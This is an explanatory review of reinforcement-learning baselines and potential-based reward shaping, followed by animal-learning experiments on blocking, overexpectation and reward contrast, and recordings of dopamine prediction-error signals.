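The usual explanation for why baselines help is that they reduce variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this explanation by comparing baselines that give the same variance. For any policy, one baseline gives the lowest variance, and baselines equally far above and below it raise the variance by the same amount. In the example with A and B, baselines of 7 and 9 both give a variance of 0.25.

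They mostly studied the natural policy gradient. With softmax, this variant changes only the chosen action's logit and divides the signal by that action's probability. Their main test had three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started by choosing the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. All fifteen runs reached the best action when the baseline was half a unit above the lowest-variance one, but some settled on the action worth 0.7 when it was half a unit below. Both baselines gave the same variance, so variance can't explain the difference.

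Chung and colleagues explain the baseline's effect by the sign of the learning signal. A low baseline makes most signals positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most signals negative, which pushes the learner towards actions it hasn't just taken. Learning can then be slow, but the learner is less likely to get stuck.

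The simplest case has two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 gives a signal of +1. In 100 runs at each of three increasing learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% ended up on the action with no reward. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 avoids this, because every update then favours the better action.

Some of the three-action runs also failed with the lowest-variance baseline. Chung and colleagues proved that in such a task this baseline can leave the learner permanently choosing a worse action, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards always leads it to the best action, despite having higher variance.

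A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, with a goal worth 1 in the furthest room and goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 on the way. Policies trained with low baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck. When the baseline was set one unit below the value that minimises variance, the learner ended up unable to reach any goal in time. Learners with higher baselines earned more but didn't fully converge on the best policy. This evidence is weaker than the proofs because it comes from a single small task in which the learner had exact action values, but the proofs cover only one-step choices.

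Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the policy's average reward works well as a baseline for the natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, if all rewards are positive, each reward makes the chosen action more likely, even when that action is mediocre. If the learner happens to pick a mediocre action several times in a row, the probability of trying anything else can shrink exponentially, fast enough that the learner may never try another action.

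The average-reward baseline slows this down. As the policy concentrates on one action, its average reward approaches that action's reward, and the signal for that action shrinks towards zero. If the learner picks A 99% of the time, its average reward is 6.04, so a reward of 6 gives a signal of −0.04, compared with +6 without a baseline. Mei and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate, the learner keeps trying every action often enough to end up on the best one. The variance of the updates has no upper limit with or without the baseline, and the researchers conclude that the baseline's main benefit is to make the updates less aggressive.

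Learning can still be very slow despite this guarantee. In one of their simulations, the best of twenty actions paid 0.97 on average, the second best paid 0.95, and individual rewards were very noisy. The learner initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to move away from it. The proofs also assume that the learner knows its exact average reward. In practice, the learner has to estimate this average, and Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CoRPO* that a common method for training language models estimates it from only 4 to 16 sampled answers.

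Another way to avoid getting stuck is to choose actions with a separate policy that keeps trying them all. Chung and colleagues proved that, with importance weights, this learner converges on the best action for any baseline that stays within fixed limits, as long as no action's probability of being tried shrinks too quickly.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Programmers sometimes use shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This is riskier than subtracting a baseline, because it changes the problem the learner is solving. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle with four positions on the way to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the programmer adds 3 for every move forwards, riding one position forwards and back gives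 a total of +2 − 1 = +1. By repeating this forever, the rider can collect more reward than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The programmer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

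added reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forwards still gains 3, but a move back loses 3. Riding forwards and back now gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

The general proof uses the same telescoping sum as the previous section. Over a whole episode, the potentials in the middle cancel, and if the final potential is zero, the added rewards total −Φ(start). This total is the same for every policy from a given starting point, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the programmer knows more about the task.

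The added reward has the same form as the temporal-difference error without the reward r. If the potentials equal the values under the best policy, the shaped reward is the temporal-difference error for those values. It averages zero for the best actions and less than zero for all others. A learner can therefore find the best policy from rewards that are never positive on average, even if the original rewards were all positive.

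Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, showed that shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's starting estimates. For example, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 might move from a situation with a potential of 5 to one with a potential of 10 and receive no ordinary reward. If all its estimates start at 0, the shaping reward and the error are both 0.9 × 10 − 5 = +4. A second learner that gets no shaping reward but starts with estimates of 5 and 10 has the same error, 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = +4.

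Wiewiora proved that the two learners' errors stay identical as long as they have the same experiences. The second learner's estimates are always higher by the situation's potential, which is the same for every action. Both learners therefore choose each action with the same probability under softmax or a rule that always takes the highest estimate. An observer who saw only their errors and choices could not tell which learner had received extra rewards and which had started with higher expectations.

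*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this match unrealistically strict. Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each action in each situation, and he left open what happens when a learner has to represent situations more coarsely.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds it quickly. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can act like pessimistic starting values, which in some tasks make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. Even with a perfect potential, a learner can keep searching. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the values under the best policy as potentials. The correct shaped value of a best action is then 0. If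 every estimate also starts at 0, trying a best action produces no error, and its estimate stays level with those of untried actions. Starting the estimates slightly below 0 solves the problem, because the first best action the learner tries then produces a positive error, which raises its estimate above the rest.

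## Animal behaviour when rewards differ from what was expected

Psychologists inferred prediction errors from behaviour long before neuroscientists recorded similar signals in the brain. Researchers test for these errors with experiments in which an error-based theory of learning and a simpler theory predict different behaviour. The simpler theory is usually that an animal learns about any cue that comes shortly before something important, such as food or a shock.

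### Blocking

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin tested the simpler theory on rats that pressed a bar for food. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, describes the design. One group of rats went through three steps:

1. They heard a noise followed by a brief foot shock, 16 times.
2. They got the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock, eight times.
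3. They saw the light alone, with no shock.

The other group skipped the first step. Both groups had therefore had eight pairings of the light with the shock.

A frightened rat stops pressing the bar, so Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio. This is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0 means the rat stopped completely, and 0.5 means the cue made no difference. The light gave a ratio of about 0.05 in the rats that had skipped the first step, but 0.45 in the rats that had already been trained with the noise, because that training had blocked learning about the light.

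The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this result. Give the shock a size of 10 and each cue a learning rate of 0.2:

| Group | Noise's prediction before the light joins it | First error with both cues | Light's prediction after eight trials with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Both cues from the start | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |

The same arithmetic predicts unblocking. If the shock grew from 10 to 16 when the light was added, the error would be about +6, and the light would eventually take up half of it. Dudhabhate and Costa report that animals do learn about the added cue if the experimenter changes the amount of the outcome, and that changing the outcome's sensory properties can also restore learning. An error in the amount of reward can't explain the second result, because a different food of equal worth leaves the error at zero.

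Blocking can also be explained without prediction error. Under Miller and Matzel's 1988 comparator hypothesis, the rats do learn about the light, but they respond weakly to it because the noise is a better predictor of the shock. In *Reasoning Rats*, Beckers, Miller and colleagues argue that blocking depends on what the animals can infer about causes. For example, blocking is weaker in rats that have learned that two cues together produce no bigger an outcome than either alone. Those rats have less reason to conclude that the light does nothing, since they wouldn't expect it to make the shock bigger even if it were a cause.

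### Fifteen failed attempts

By the 2000s, researchers had reported blocking in people, rabbits, honeybees, snails and many other animals. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, wanted a reliable blocking procedure for brain research but reported 15 failures to produce the effect. They tested mice and rats with food or shocks, using procedures based on published experiments that had found blocking. Their control animals first learned about a different cue, so they had as much experience of the food or shock as the animals in the blocking group.

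None of the 15 experiments showed a statistically significant blocking effect. The last was an exact copy of a published experiment, registered in advance, with 60 rats and an estimated chance of more than 90% of detecting an effect as large as the original. The pooled results were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking effect as if there was one. That ratio was still five after Maes and colleagues excluded every experiment in which very low or very high responding might have hidden a difference. They did not doubt that blocking exists, but concluded that it is harder to obtain than the literature suggests, and suggested that journals may have mostly published the successes.

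Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of these failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, both paired cues were sounds. According to several newer theories, animals tend to treat similar cues as a single whole, so what they know about one sound carries over only partly to the pair. If a sound predicts a reward of 10 but only half of that prediction carries over, the error is 5 rather than 0, so the animal still has something to learn. In three more experiments, the control animals barely responded to the cue, so blocking could hardly have lowered responding any further.

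In the two remaining experiments, both with mice, a light was expected to block a tone. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, found that a light blocked a sound after 200 training trials but not after 80, even though the mice's responses to the light had levelled off by then. Their prediction may have kept growing after their behaviour stopped changing. If so, steady responding, the usual sign that training is complete, would be misleading.

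Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, replied that many published experiments had found blocking with two cues of the same kind. The theories Soto cited predict a complete absence of blocking only under extreme assumptions, which nobody had made beforehand. Maes and colleagues also estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting the effect. At 70%, the chance of all ten failing would be about six in a million. But the 70% figure relies on published effect sizes, which would be too large if journals had favoured successful experiments.

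Seraganian also points out that Kamin used only the first test of the light, whereas Maes and colleagues averaged over several. Each test without a shock or food weakens the response in both groups, which can shrink the difference between them.

These replies make the failures less damaging to error rules, though they explain some of the failures only after the fact. Soto also lists several effects besides blocking that support error rules, including overexpectation.

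### Overexpectation

If two fully trained cues appear together and bring only the usual reward, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that responding to each will fall.

Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, tested this with 32 mice. In the simplest version, cues A, B and X always ended with a sugar pellet, and cue Y never did. The mice then got A paired with X and B paired with Y, with one pellet after each pair. The rule gives an error of 10 − (10 + 10) = −10 for A and X, and 10 − (10 + 0) = 0 for B and Y. At first, the mice put their heads into the food tray more often during A and X than during B and Y, as if they had added the two predictions. This extra responding disappeared over three sessions, and in later tests with single cues they responded less to A than to B. Since A and B had the same history of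 pellets, the weaker response to A can't be due to a general loss of appetite or to less practice.

The experiment also tested what the mice expected. For half of them, A and X lasted 10 seconds on average instead of 20 and brought a pellet only half the time, so these mice got the same amount of food per second of cue but half as much per trial. If they had added up pellets per trial, they would have expected ½ + ½ = 1 pellet from the pair, and there would have been no error. Yet their responding to A fell about as much as the other mice's. In a follow-up, after a pair of cues ended without food, mice searched the tray more if those cues had always brought food before. The mice had evidently learned both the rate and the probability of reward, so calculating their error requires choosing which expectation to use.

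In *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect*, Terao, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022) found overexpectation in crickets. Thirsty crickets learned that an odour meant water, and the next day that a visual pattern did too. Some then got the odour and pattern together, followed by water, four times. Afterwards, they preferred the odour less than crickets that had skipped this stage did. They also preferred it less than crickets that had got the odour with an unfamiliar pattern, so the extra trials alone didn't cause the drop.

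A day later, the crickets' preference for the odour had partly returned without any more training. Rescorla had seen a similar recovery in rats. His rule doesn't predict this recovery, because it stores a single number for each cue and has no way to raise that number overnight. The crickets must have kept some of what they first learned, even while their behaviour no longer showed it.

### Errors that control attention

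Two theories from the decade or so after Kamin's experiments explain blocking through attention. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that an animal compares the outcome with each cue's own prediction, instead of adding the predictions together:

change in a cue's value = attention to that cue × (reward − that cue's value)

In Mackintosh's theory, attention to a cue rises if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls if it does no better. In Kamin's experiment, the noise predicts the shock much better than the light does, so the rats stop attending to the light. This loss of attention takes at least one trial, because the rats can't compare the cues until the shock arrives. Terao and colleagues found blocking in crickets after a single trial with both cues, which favours the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Overexpectation also favours that rule. If A and X each predict 10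 and are then presented together with a reward of 10, each cue's own error is zero, so Mackintosh's equation doesn't predict the fall in responding.

John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that attention to a cue depends on how surprising the outcome was on the previous trial:

attention = size of the last prediction error, whether positive or negative

In Pearce and Hall's account, the error controls how much the animal learns, but its sign doesn't determine what the animal learns. Suppose a tone predicts a reward of 10, and the experimenter adds a light and cuts the reward to 6. The Rescorla–Wagner error is −4, and repeated trials bring the light's value down to −2. According to Pearce and Hall, however, the surprise makes the animal attend more closely to the light, so it may learn that the light comes before food and respond more to it.

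Attention theories also explain latent inhibition. If an animal meets a cue many times with no consequence, it later learns more slowly that the cue predicts food. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the early trials should make no difference, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing. In Pearce and Hall's equation, the lack of surprise reduces attention to the cue to zero, so the animal learns more slowly at first when food begins to follow it. Past prediction errors can thus affect how quickly an animal learns as well as what it expects.

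### When a reward gets worse

In 1928, Otto Tinklepaugh let macaque monkeys watch him hide food, and sometimes secretly replaced a piece of banana with lettuce. Knight, Klepac and Kralik (2013), in *Too Good to Be True*, note that the monkeys reacted badly to the lettuce when they expected banana. These reactions show that the monkeys expected something better, but they do not show how the error changed the monkeys' later behaviour.

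In 1942, Leo Crespi changed the amount of food that rats found at the end of a runway. The rats slowed down when he cut the reward and sped up when he raised it, in both cases more than the new amount seemed to justify. He called these results the depression effect and the elation effect (Di Lollo and Lumsden, 1962, *The Crespi Effect*). Later psychologists mostly call them negative and positive contrast, terms that don't imply anything about what the rats feel.

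*Negative contrast effect as a function of magnitude of reward decrement* used five groups of 12 rats. Each group ran for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 small pellets once a day for 20 days, and then every rat got 1 pellet for 14 more runs. During training, rats with larger rewards ran faster. After the switch to 1 pellet, negative contrast was greatest in the rats whose reward had been cut the most.

A simple error rule has trouble explaining how rats behave when a reward shrinks. When a reward drops from 10 to 6, the learned value falls towards 6 but never below it, so a rat used to 10 should run at least as fast as one that has always had 6. Instead, it may run more slowly for a time, although both get the same food. The difference usually doesn't last. *Reward magnitude shifts* notes that after relatively few trials such rats run at the same speed as rats that have only known the small reward. If the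 large reward then returns, they also adjust to it faster than rats meeting it for the first time, which is further evidence that animals store more than a single current value.

Charles Flaherty and others studied negative contrast with sugar water, typically by switching rats from a 32% sucrose solution to a 4% one. In *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats*, rats were switched after 16 sessions. In their first session with the 4% solution, they drank less than rats that had always had it, but the difference was no longer significant in the second.

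Contrast may change how the drink tastes to the animal. Rodents lick in bursts, and *Memory-dependent effects on palatability in mice* found that sweeter solutions produce longer bursts. The total amount drunk is a poorer guide to taste, because mice drink most at medium sweetness. Negative contrast shortened the bursts much as weaker sugar water did. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* gave animals 4% sucrose in two places, one where they had previously had 32% and one where they had always had 4%. Their bursts were shorter where they had previously had 32%, though only for about two minutes, and they drank similar amounts in both places.

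If the drink does taste worse, the reward itself has fallen along with the animal's expectation. A drink normally worth 6 might be worth only 4 to an animal used to 10. An ordinary error rule would then bring the animal's learned value for the drink down towards 4, below the value learned by an animal used to the weaker drink. But the rule takes the reward as given, so it doesn't explain why a high expectation should make the drink less rewarding.

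Animals might also learn to dislike a taste that replaces a better one. In *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast*, Boakes, Badolato and Rehn (2024) switched rats from sucrose to saccharin with a new flavour added. The rats developed a weak aversion to vanilla in one experiment and an aversion to a salty flavour in another. Such aversions may explain part of the contrast effect when the new drink has a distinctive taste, but they are a weaker explanation when animals only get fewer pellets of the same food.

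### Frustration

In the 1950s, Abram Amsel developed the best-known theory of why an animal does worse after losing a reward. He proposed that missing an expected reward produces frustration, an unpleasant state that can briefly make behaviour more vigorous. After several such experiences, the cues on the way to the goal produce some of the frustration in advance. A rat in a runway then tends both to approach the food and to avoid the place where it was frustrated. A rat that has always had the small reward tends only to approach, so it runs faster. Amsel inferred frustration from the rats' behaviour, and his theory does not depend on what they feel.

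A crude calculation shows how such a reaction could produce contrast. It assumes that the strength of running equals the learned value plus twice the latest error. When a rat used to 10 gets 6, the error is −4 and the learned value falls to 9.2, so the strength is 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. Over the next two runs, the strength rises to 2.2 and then 2.9, and it keeps rising towards 6 as the errors shrink. The multiplier of two is arbitrary, but the pattern matches the behaviour of real rats, which fall below the comparison group and then catch up.

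The calculation also fits a result that Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman reported in 1962. When they lowered the reward in many small steps, their rats slowed down gradually without showing contrast. For a given learning rate, the errors add up to the same total whether the reward drops suddenly or slowly, so contrast seems to depend on the size of each error rather than on the total.

*Performance to varied reward following continuous reward training in the runway* (Calef, Hopkins and colleagues, 1973) compared Amsel's theory with John Capaldi's, in which the after-effect of the last reward acts as a cue for the next run. Rats that had always received a large reward began to get a mixture of large and small ones. If only the last reward mattered, they should have kept running fast after a large one. They slowed down after both large and small rewards, which fits Amsel's theory better, because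 in that theory the runway itself would have come to produce frustration.

Amsel also used frustration to explain why animals often take longer to give up after intermittent reward than after constant reward. An error rule on its own tends to predict the opposite. If a cue always brings 10 units of reward, its value is 10, and if it brings 10 half the time, its value is about 5. Once the rewards stop, with a learning rate of 0.2, the first value falls below 1 in 11 trials and the second in 8. In Amsel's account, animals on intermittent reward often feel frustrated and then find food on a later run, so they learn to keep going despite the frustration.

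A theory in which animals judge whether the situation has changed could also explain this, since a few unrewarded trials in a row are normal when reward has been intermittent. The effect also doesn't always appear. In Sanderson and colleagues' other experiments, mice stopped responding at similar rates after constant and intermittent reward when both gave the same amount of food per second of cue, although an earlier experiment that matched the amount of food in this way had found a difference.

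### When a reward gets better

If large errors affect behaviour directly, a sudden improvement in reward should make animals respond more than animals that have always had the better reward. The evidence for this effect, called positive contrast, is weaker. Kenneth Spence objected in 1956 that Crespi's rats had still been speeding up when the reward rose, so they might have run faster later anyway. Others have since found positive contrast after as many as 60 training runs, but it has been much harder to reproduce than negative contrast. Rats that already run close to their top speed also have little room to speed up.

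The evidence in monkeys is even weaker. Knight and colleagues note that Tinklepaugh saw no clear reaction when his monkeys found better food than they expected. Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026), in *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, dropped food into a small tower in front of 19 capuchins, then lifted the tower to reveal either the same food or a different one. The monkeys took longer to eat low-value food, but having seen better food go in made no detectable difference. They also showed no clear sign of elation when the food was better than what they had seen go in. Since they didn't detectably react to a swap to worse food either, the test may not have created a strong expectation. Each monkey saw only two swaps, and 15 of the 19 had taken part in an earlier experiment in which capuchins did explore the apparatus more after a swap.

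Knight and colleagues showed each of two rhesus monkeys a piece of food for three seconds, then offered it the same food or a different one. The monkeys were slower to accept food they hadn't expected. They turned their heads away most often when they had seen a cereal pellet and were offered a marshmallow, though they accepted the marshmallow every time. Knight and colleagues suggest that monkeys have one process that responds negatively to any failed prediction and another that evaluates the food. The experiment is weak evidence for separate processes because it tested only two animals, but it does show that a monkey can recoil from an outcome that is better than it expected.

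## Recordings of dopamine neurons

Blocking and overexpectation suggest that animals learn from prediction errors, but behaviour can't show whether any part of the brain signals these errors. The best-known candidates are midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. They lie in two neighbouring regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure that helps animals learn and choose actions. Many of the recordings below come from the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

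### What researchers record

Most of the evidence comes from fine electrodes that pick up spikes, the electrical pulses a neuron sends along its fibre. Dopamine neurons normally produce only a few spikes a second. Brief bursts and pauses in this activity are called phasic, to distinguish them from slower changes in the background rate.

An electrode doesn't reveal which chemical a neuron releases, so researchers in older experiments assumed that a neuron was a dopamine neuron if it had unusually wide spikes and a low firing rate. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a more reliable method from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Researchers make a mouse's dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then identify them by checking which neurons fire in response to a flash.

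Researchers can also measure dopamine itself with fast-scan cyclic voltammetry. They rapidly change the voltage on a carbon fibre in the brain and measure the current that nearby dopamine produces. This shows how much dopamine reaches a region, but not which neurons released it. In people, researchers can use such electrodes only during brain surgery or when a patient already needs implants. Most human evidence comes from brain scans, which track blood oxygen, and from electrodes on the scalp.

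All of these methods yield correlations. If a neuron fires more after an unexpected drop of juice, it might be responding to the prediction error, the surprise, the taste or the animal's movement towards the spout. A good experiment separates these possibilities. But even if the firing matched the prediction error perfectly, that wouldn't show that the brain learns from the signal, or that the animal feels anything.

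### Bursts and pauses

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from monkeys with the errors in temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got fruit juice for doing so. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired a burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

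These three patterns have the same signs as the errors in the earlier example: +8.1 at the light, 0 at an expected reward and −10 at a missing one. The pause came more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between to trigger it, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons responded with bursts to events such as food, juice and novel objects. Such counts depend partly on the statistical test. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* compared the first five trials after a change in reward with the last five. Of 44 neurons in normal rats, 13 changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards and 7 did when expected rewards were omitted, although the group as a whole shifted in the predicted directions. With so few trials, the test would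 have missed many small changes. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the prediction-error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the lower striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens.

Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts, so the neurons weren't responding to just any noticeable event. Novel objects did produce bursts, but usually for only a few presentations. *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling* (2016) cites more than three decades of evidence that some dopamine neurons also burst after unrewarding or unpleasant events. It proposes that the response has a fast part, triggered by anything noticeable, and a slightly later part that reflects the prediction error.

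### Neurons and blocked cues

A neuron could show all three patterns if it just learned to respond to whatever the animal had seen together with juice. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) tested this in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* by repeating Kamin's blocking experiment with monkeys and juice.

The monkeys first learned that picture A came before juice and picture B didn't. Next, they saw A together with a new picture, X, and B together with another new picture, Y. Juice followed both pairs. X and Y were paired with juice equally often, but only the juice after B and Y was a surprise. In the last stage, the monkeys saw X and Y each on its own.

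The monkeys licked the spout for a median of 323 milliseconds in the two seconds after Y appeared, compared with a median of zero after X. They had looked at all four pictures, so they hadn't overlooked X. The neurons showed a similar difference. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 burst after Y but not X, 16 burst after both, 30 burst after neither, and none burst only after X.

Waelti and colleagues also recorded the response to the juice while the monkeys were learning about the pairs. Early on, 19 of 38 neurons burst after the surprising juice that followed the pair B and Y, while only 9 burst after the expected juice that followed the pair A and X. Later, when Y appeared alone and no juice came, 30 of the 85 neurons paused, compared with only one after X.

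Half of the 16 neurons that responded to both X and Y fired a brief burst and then paused. Most of the 16 had also responded to B before it was paired with juice, so they were probably reacting to its resemblance to the rewarded pictures. The experiment is strong evidence against the simpler explanation, because if pairing with juice were enough for learning, the responses to X and Y should have been equal. It doesn't show whether the bursts caused the learning or only accompanied it.

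### The same juice above and below expectation

*Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, 2005) describes the closest test of this report's opening example, in which a reward of 6 counts as a shortfall. After seeing one picture, a monkey received either 0.05 or 0.15 ml of juice, with equal probability. After another picture, it received either 0.15 or 0.50 ml, also with equal probability. The monkey could therefore expect an average of 0.10 ml after the first picture and 0.325 ml after the second.

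When 0.15 ml arrived, the error was +0.05 ml after the first picture and −0.175 ml after the second. The neurons' firing rose in the first case and fell in the second, although the amount of juice was the same. The difference was highly significant across all 53 neurons, and significant in 19 of them individually. All 53 came from one monkey, but a related test in two monkeys gave a similar result. Firing didn't change when the usual 0.15 ml arrived, fell when the monkeys got 0.05 ml instead, and rose when they got 0.50 ml.

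Tobler and colleagues then found that a larger error doesn't always produce a larger response. They used three pictures, each followed half the time by a particular amount of juice (0.05, 0.15 or 0.50 ml) and half the time by none. When juice came, the error was +0.025, +0.075 or +0.25 ml, a tenfold range, but the neurons responded about equally in all three cases. The neurons could distinguish the amounts, since when juice came without any picture, 43 of 55 fired more for 0.50 ml than for 0.05 ml.

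Tobler and colleagues suggest that the brain subtracts the expected reward and then divides the result by a measure of how much the reward varies. They couldn't tell from their data which measure it uses. When the error updates a value estimate, this division acts like a separate learning rate for each picture. Positive and negative errors still balance at the average reward, so the estimate can still reach that average. But the firing alone wouldn't show whether the monkey had received slightly more juice than expected or much more.

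It also matters whether the neurons respond to the volume of juice or to its value to the monkey, since a second helping may be worth less than the first. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compared the firing of 37 neurons with each monkey's utility curve, which describes how much the monkey values different amounts of juice. The researchers estimated this curve from the monkey's choices. When recording the neurons, they delivered up to 12 different volumes of juice at unpredictable moments, so the expected reward at any instant was close to zero. The later part of the neurons' response closely followed the utility curve, with correlations of 0.94 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. This helps with the earlier problem that a prediction error depends on what a reward is worth to the animal, because the researchers could estimate that value from the animal's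 choices, independently of its neurons.

### Errors below the baseline

A neuron that normally fires five times a second can speed up a lot but slow down only a little. Bayer and Glimcher (2005) investigated how much this asymmetry matters in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. Their monkeys had to learn when to look at a target. Looking too early or too late earned nothing, and within the right period, later looks earned more. The period shifted about every 100 trials, so the monkeys' rewards kept changing.

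Bayer and Glimcher calculated which combination of the current reward and the previous ten best predicted the firing of each of 50 neurons. The current reward raised firing and the previous six or seven lowered it, with recent ones mattering most. This pattern resembles the error in the standard learning rule. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons, and on average it explained 29% of the variation in their firing. This result can't be used to estimate the share of all dopamine neurons affected by reward history, because Bayer and Glimcher included only neurons that burst after unexpected juice.

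The formula worked well for positive errors, but firing dropped to zero for all clearly negative ones, whatever their size. Bayer and Glimcher measured bursts after unexpected juice in a 150-millisecond window. The neurons' baseline was 5.3 spikes a second, or about 0.8 of a spike per window, so the count had little room to fall. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another system in the brain might carry the negative errors. In 2007, Bayer, Lau and Glimcher reported that longer pauses in firing went with larger negative errors, so the length of the pause carries some of the missing information.

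The 2005 experiment also found that the size of the prediction error did not predict how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. They changed it most after getting no reward, when the firing rate carried the least information about past rewards. The monkeys were highly trained and seem to have relied on a different strategy, even though their dopamine neurons kept responding to errors.

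Because dopamine neurons have a low baseline firing rate, averaging their responses over trials can mislead researchers. Suppose a reward of 10 comes half the time, so the errors are +5 and −5. If firing reflects the positive error in full but only a fifth of the negative one, the average response is (5 − 1) ÷ 2 = +2, although the errors average zero. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) showed that this asymmetry can produce a gradual rise in average firing before an uncertain reward, which other researchers had interpreted as a signal of the uncertainty itself.

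### Dopamine release in rats

The amount of dopamine released may track negative errors better than spikes do. *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release* (Hart, 2012) reports measurements of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats that chose between two levers, which gave either four food pellets or one. Hart, Rutledge and colleagues published the experiment in 2014.

| Lever | Average pellets | Error after four pellets | Error after one pellet |
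|---|---|---|---|
| Rich: four pellets 75% of the time | 3.25 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Poor: four pellets 25% of the time | 1.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Hart used three conditions, proposed by the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, that any prediction-error signal has to meet:

- If four pellets produce a larger signal than one after the rich lever, they must also do so after the poor lever.
- If a given number of pellets produces a larger signal after the poor lever than after the rich one, this must hold for both one and four pellets.
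- When the rat knows exactly what it will get, one and four pellets must produce the same signal.

These conditions rule out some plausible alternatives. A signal that measured only surprise, regardless of whether the reward was better or worse than expected, would fail the first condition. It would be larger for one pellet than for four after the rich lever, and larger for four than for one after the poor lever. A signal that measured the reward itself would fail the third condition, because four pellets are a bigger reward than one even when the rat expects them.

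Dopamine release met all three conditions and followed positive and negative errors on the same scale. This evidence comes from six electrodes in only four rats, but each rat completed several sessions. Hart measured dopamine over 1.1 seconds, long enough for a longer pause in firing to show up as a larger fall in dopamine. This may explain why the result differs from Bayer and Glimcher's.

In another of Hart's experiments, the probability that food followed a cue differed between groups of rats. When no food came, the error should have been most negative in the rats with the highest probability of food, but dopamine release didn't differ reliably between the groups. Hart concluded that the balance between positive and negative errors depends on the task and on the range of errors. In the lever experiment, rats got at least a pellet of food, whereas in this one they could get nothing.

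### How the brain subtracts the expectation

An expectation can reduce a neuron's response by subtraction, which learning rules based on prediction error require, or by division. Suppose unexpected rewards of 2, 6 and 10 produce responses of 2, 6 and 10. Subtracting an expectation of 4 changes these responses to −2, +2 and +6. Dividing them by 2 instead gives 1, 3 and 5, so every reward would still produce a positive response.

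Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, compared the two possibilities in mice. They gave different amounts of water, either without warning or after an odour that predicted water. The odour lowered the dopamine neurons' responses to small and large amounts by about the same number of spikes, as subtraction predicts. Eshel and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have rarely seen neurons subtract this way.

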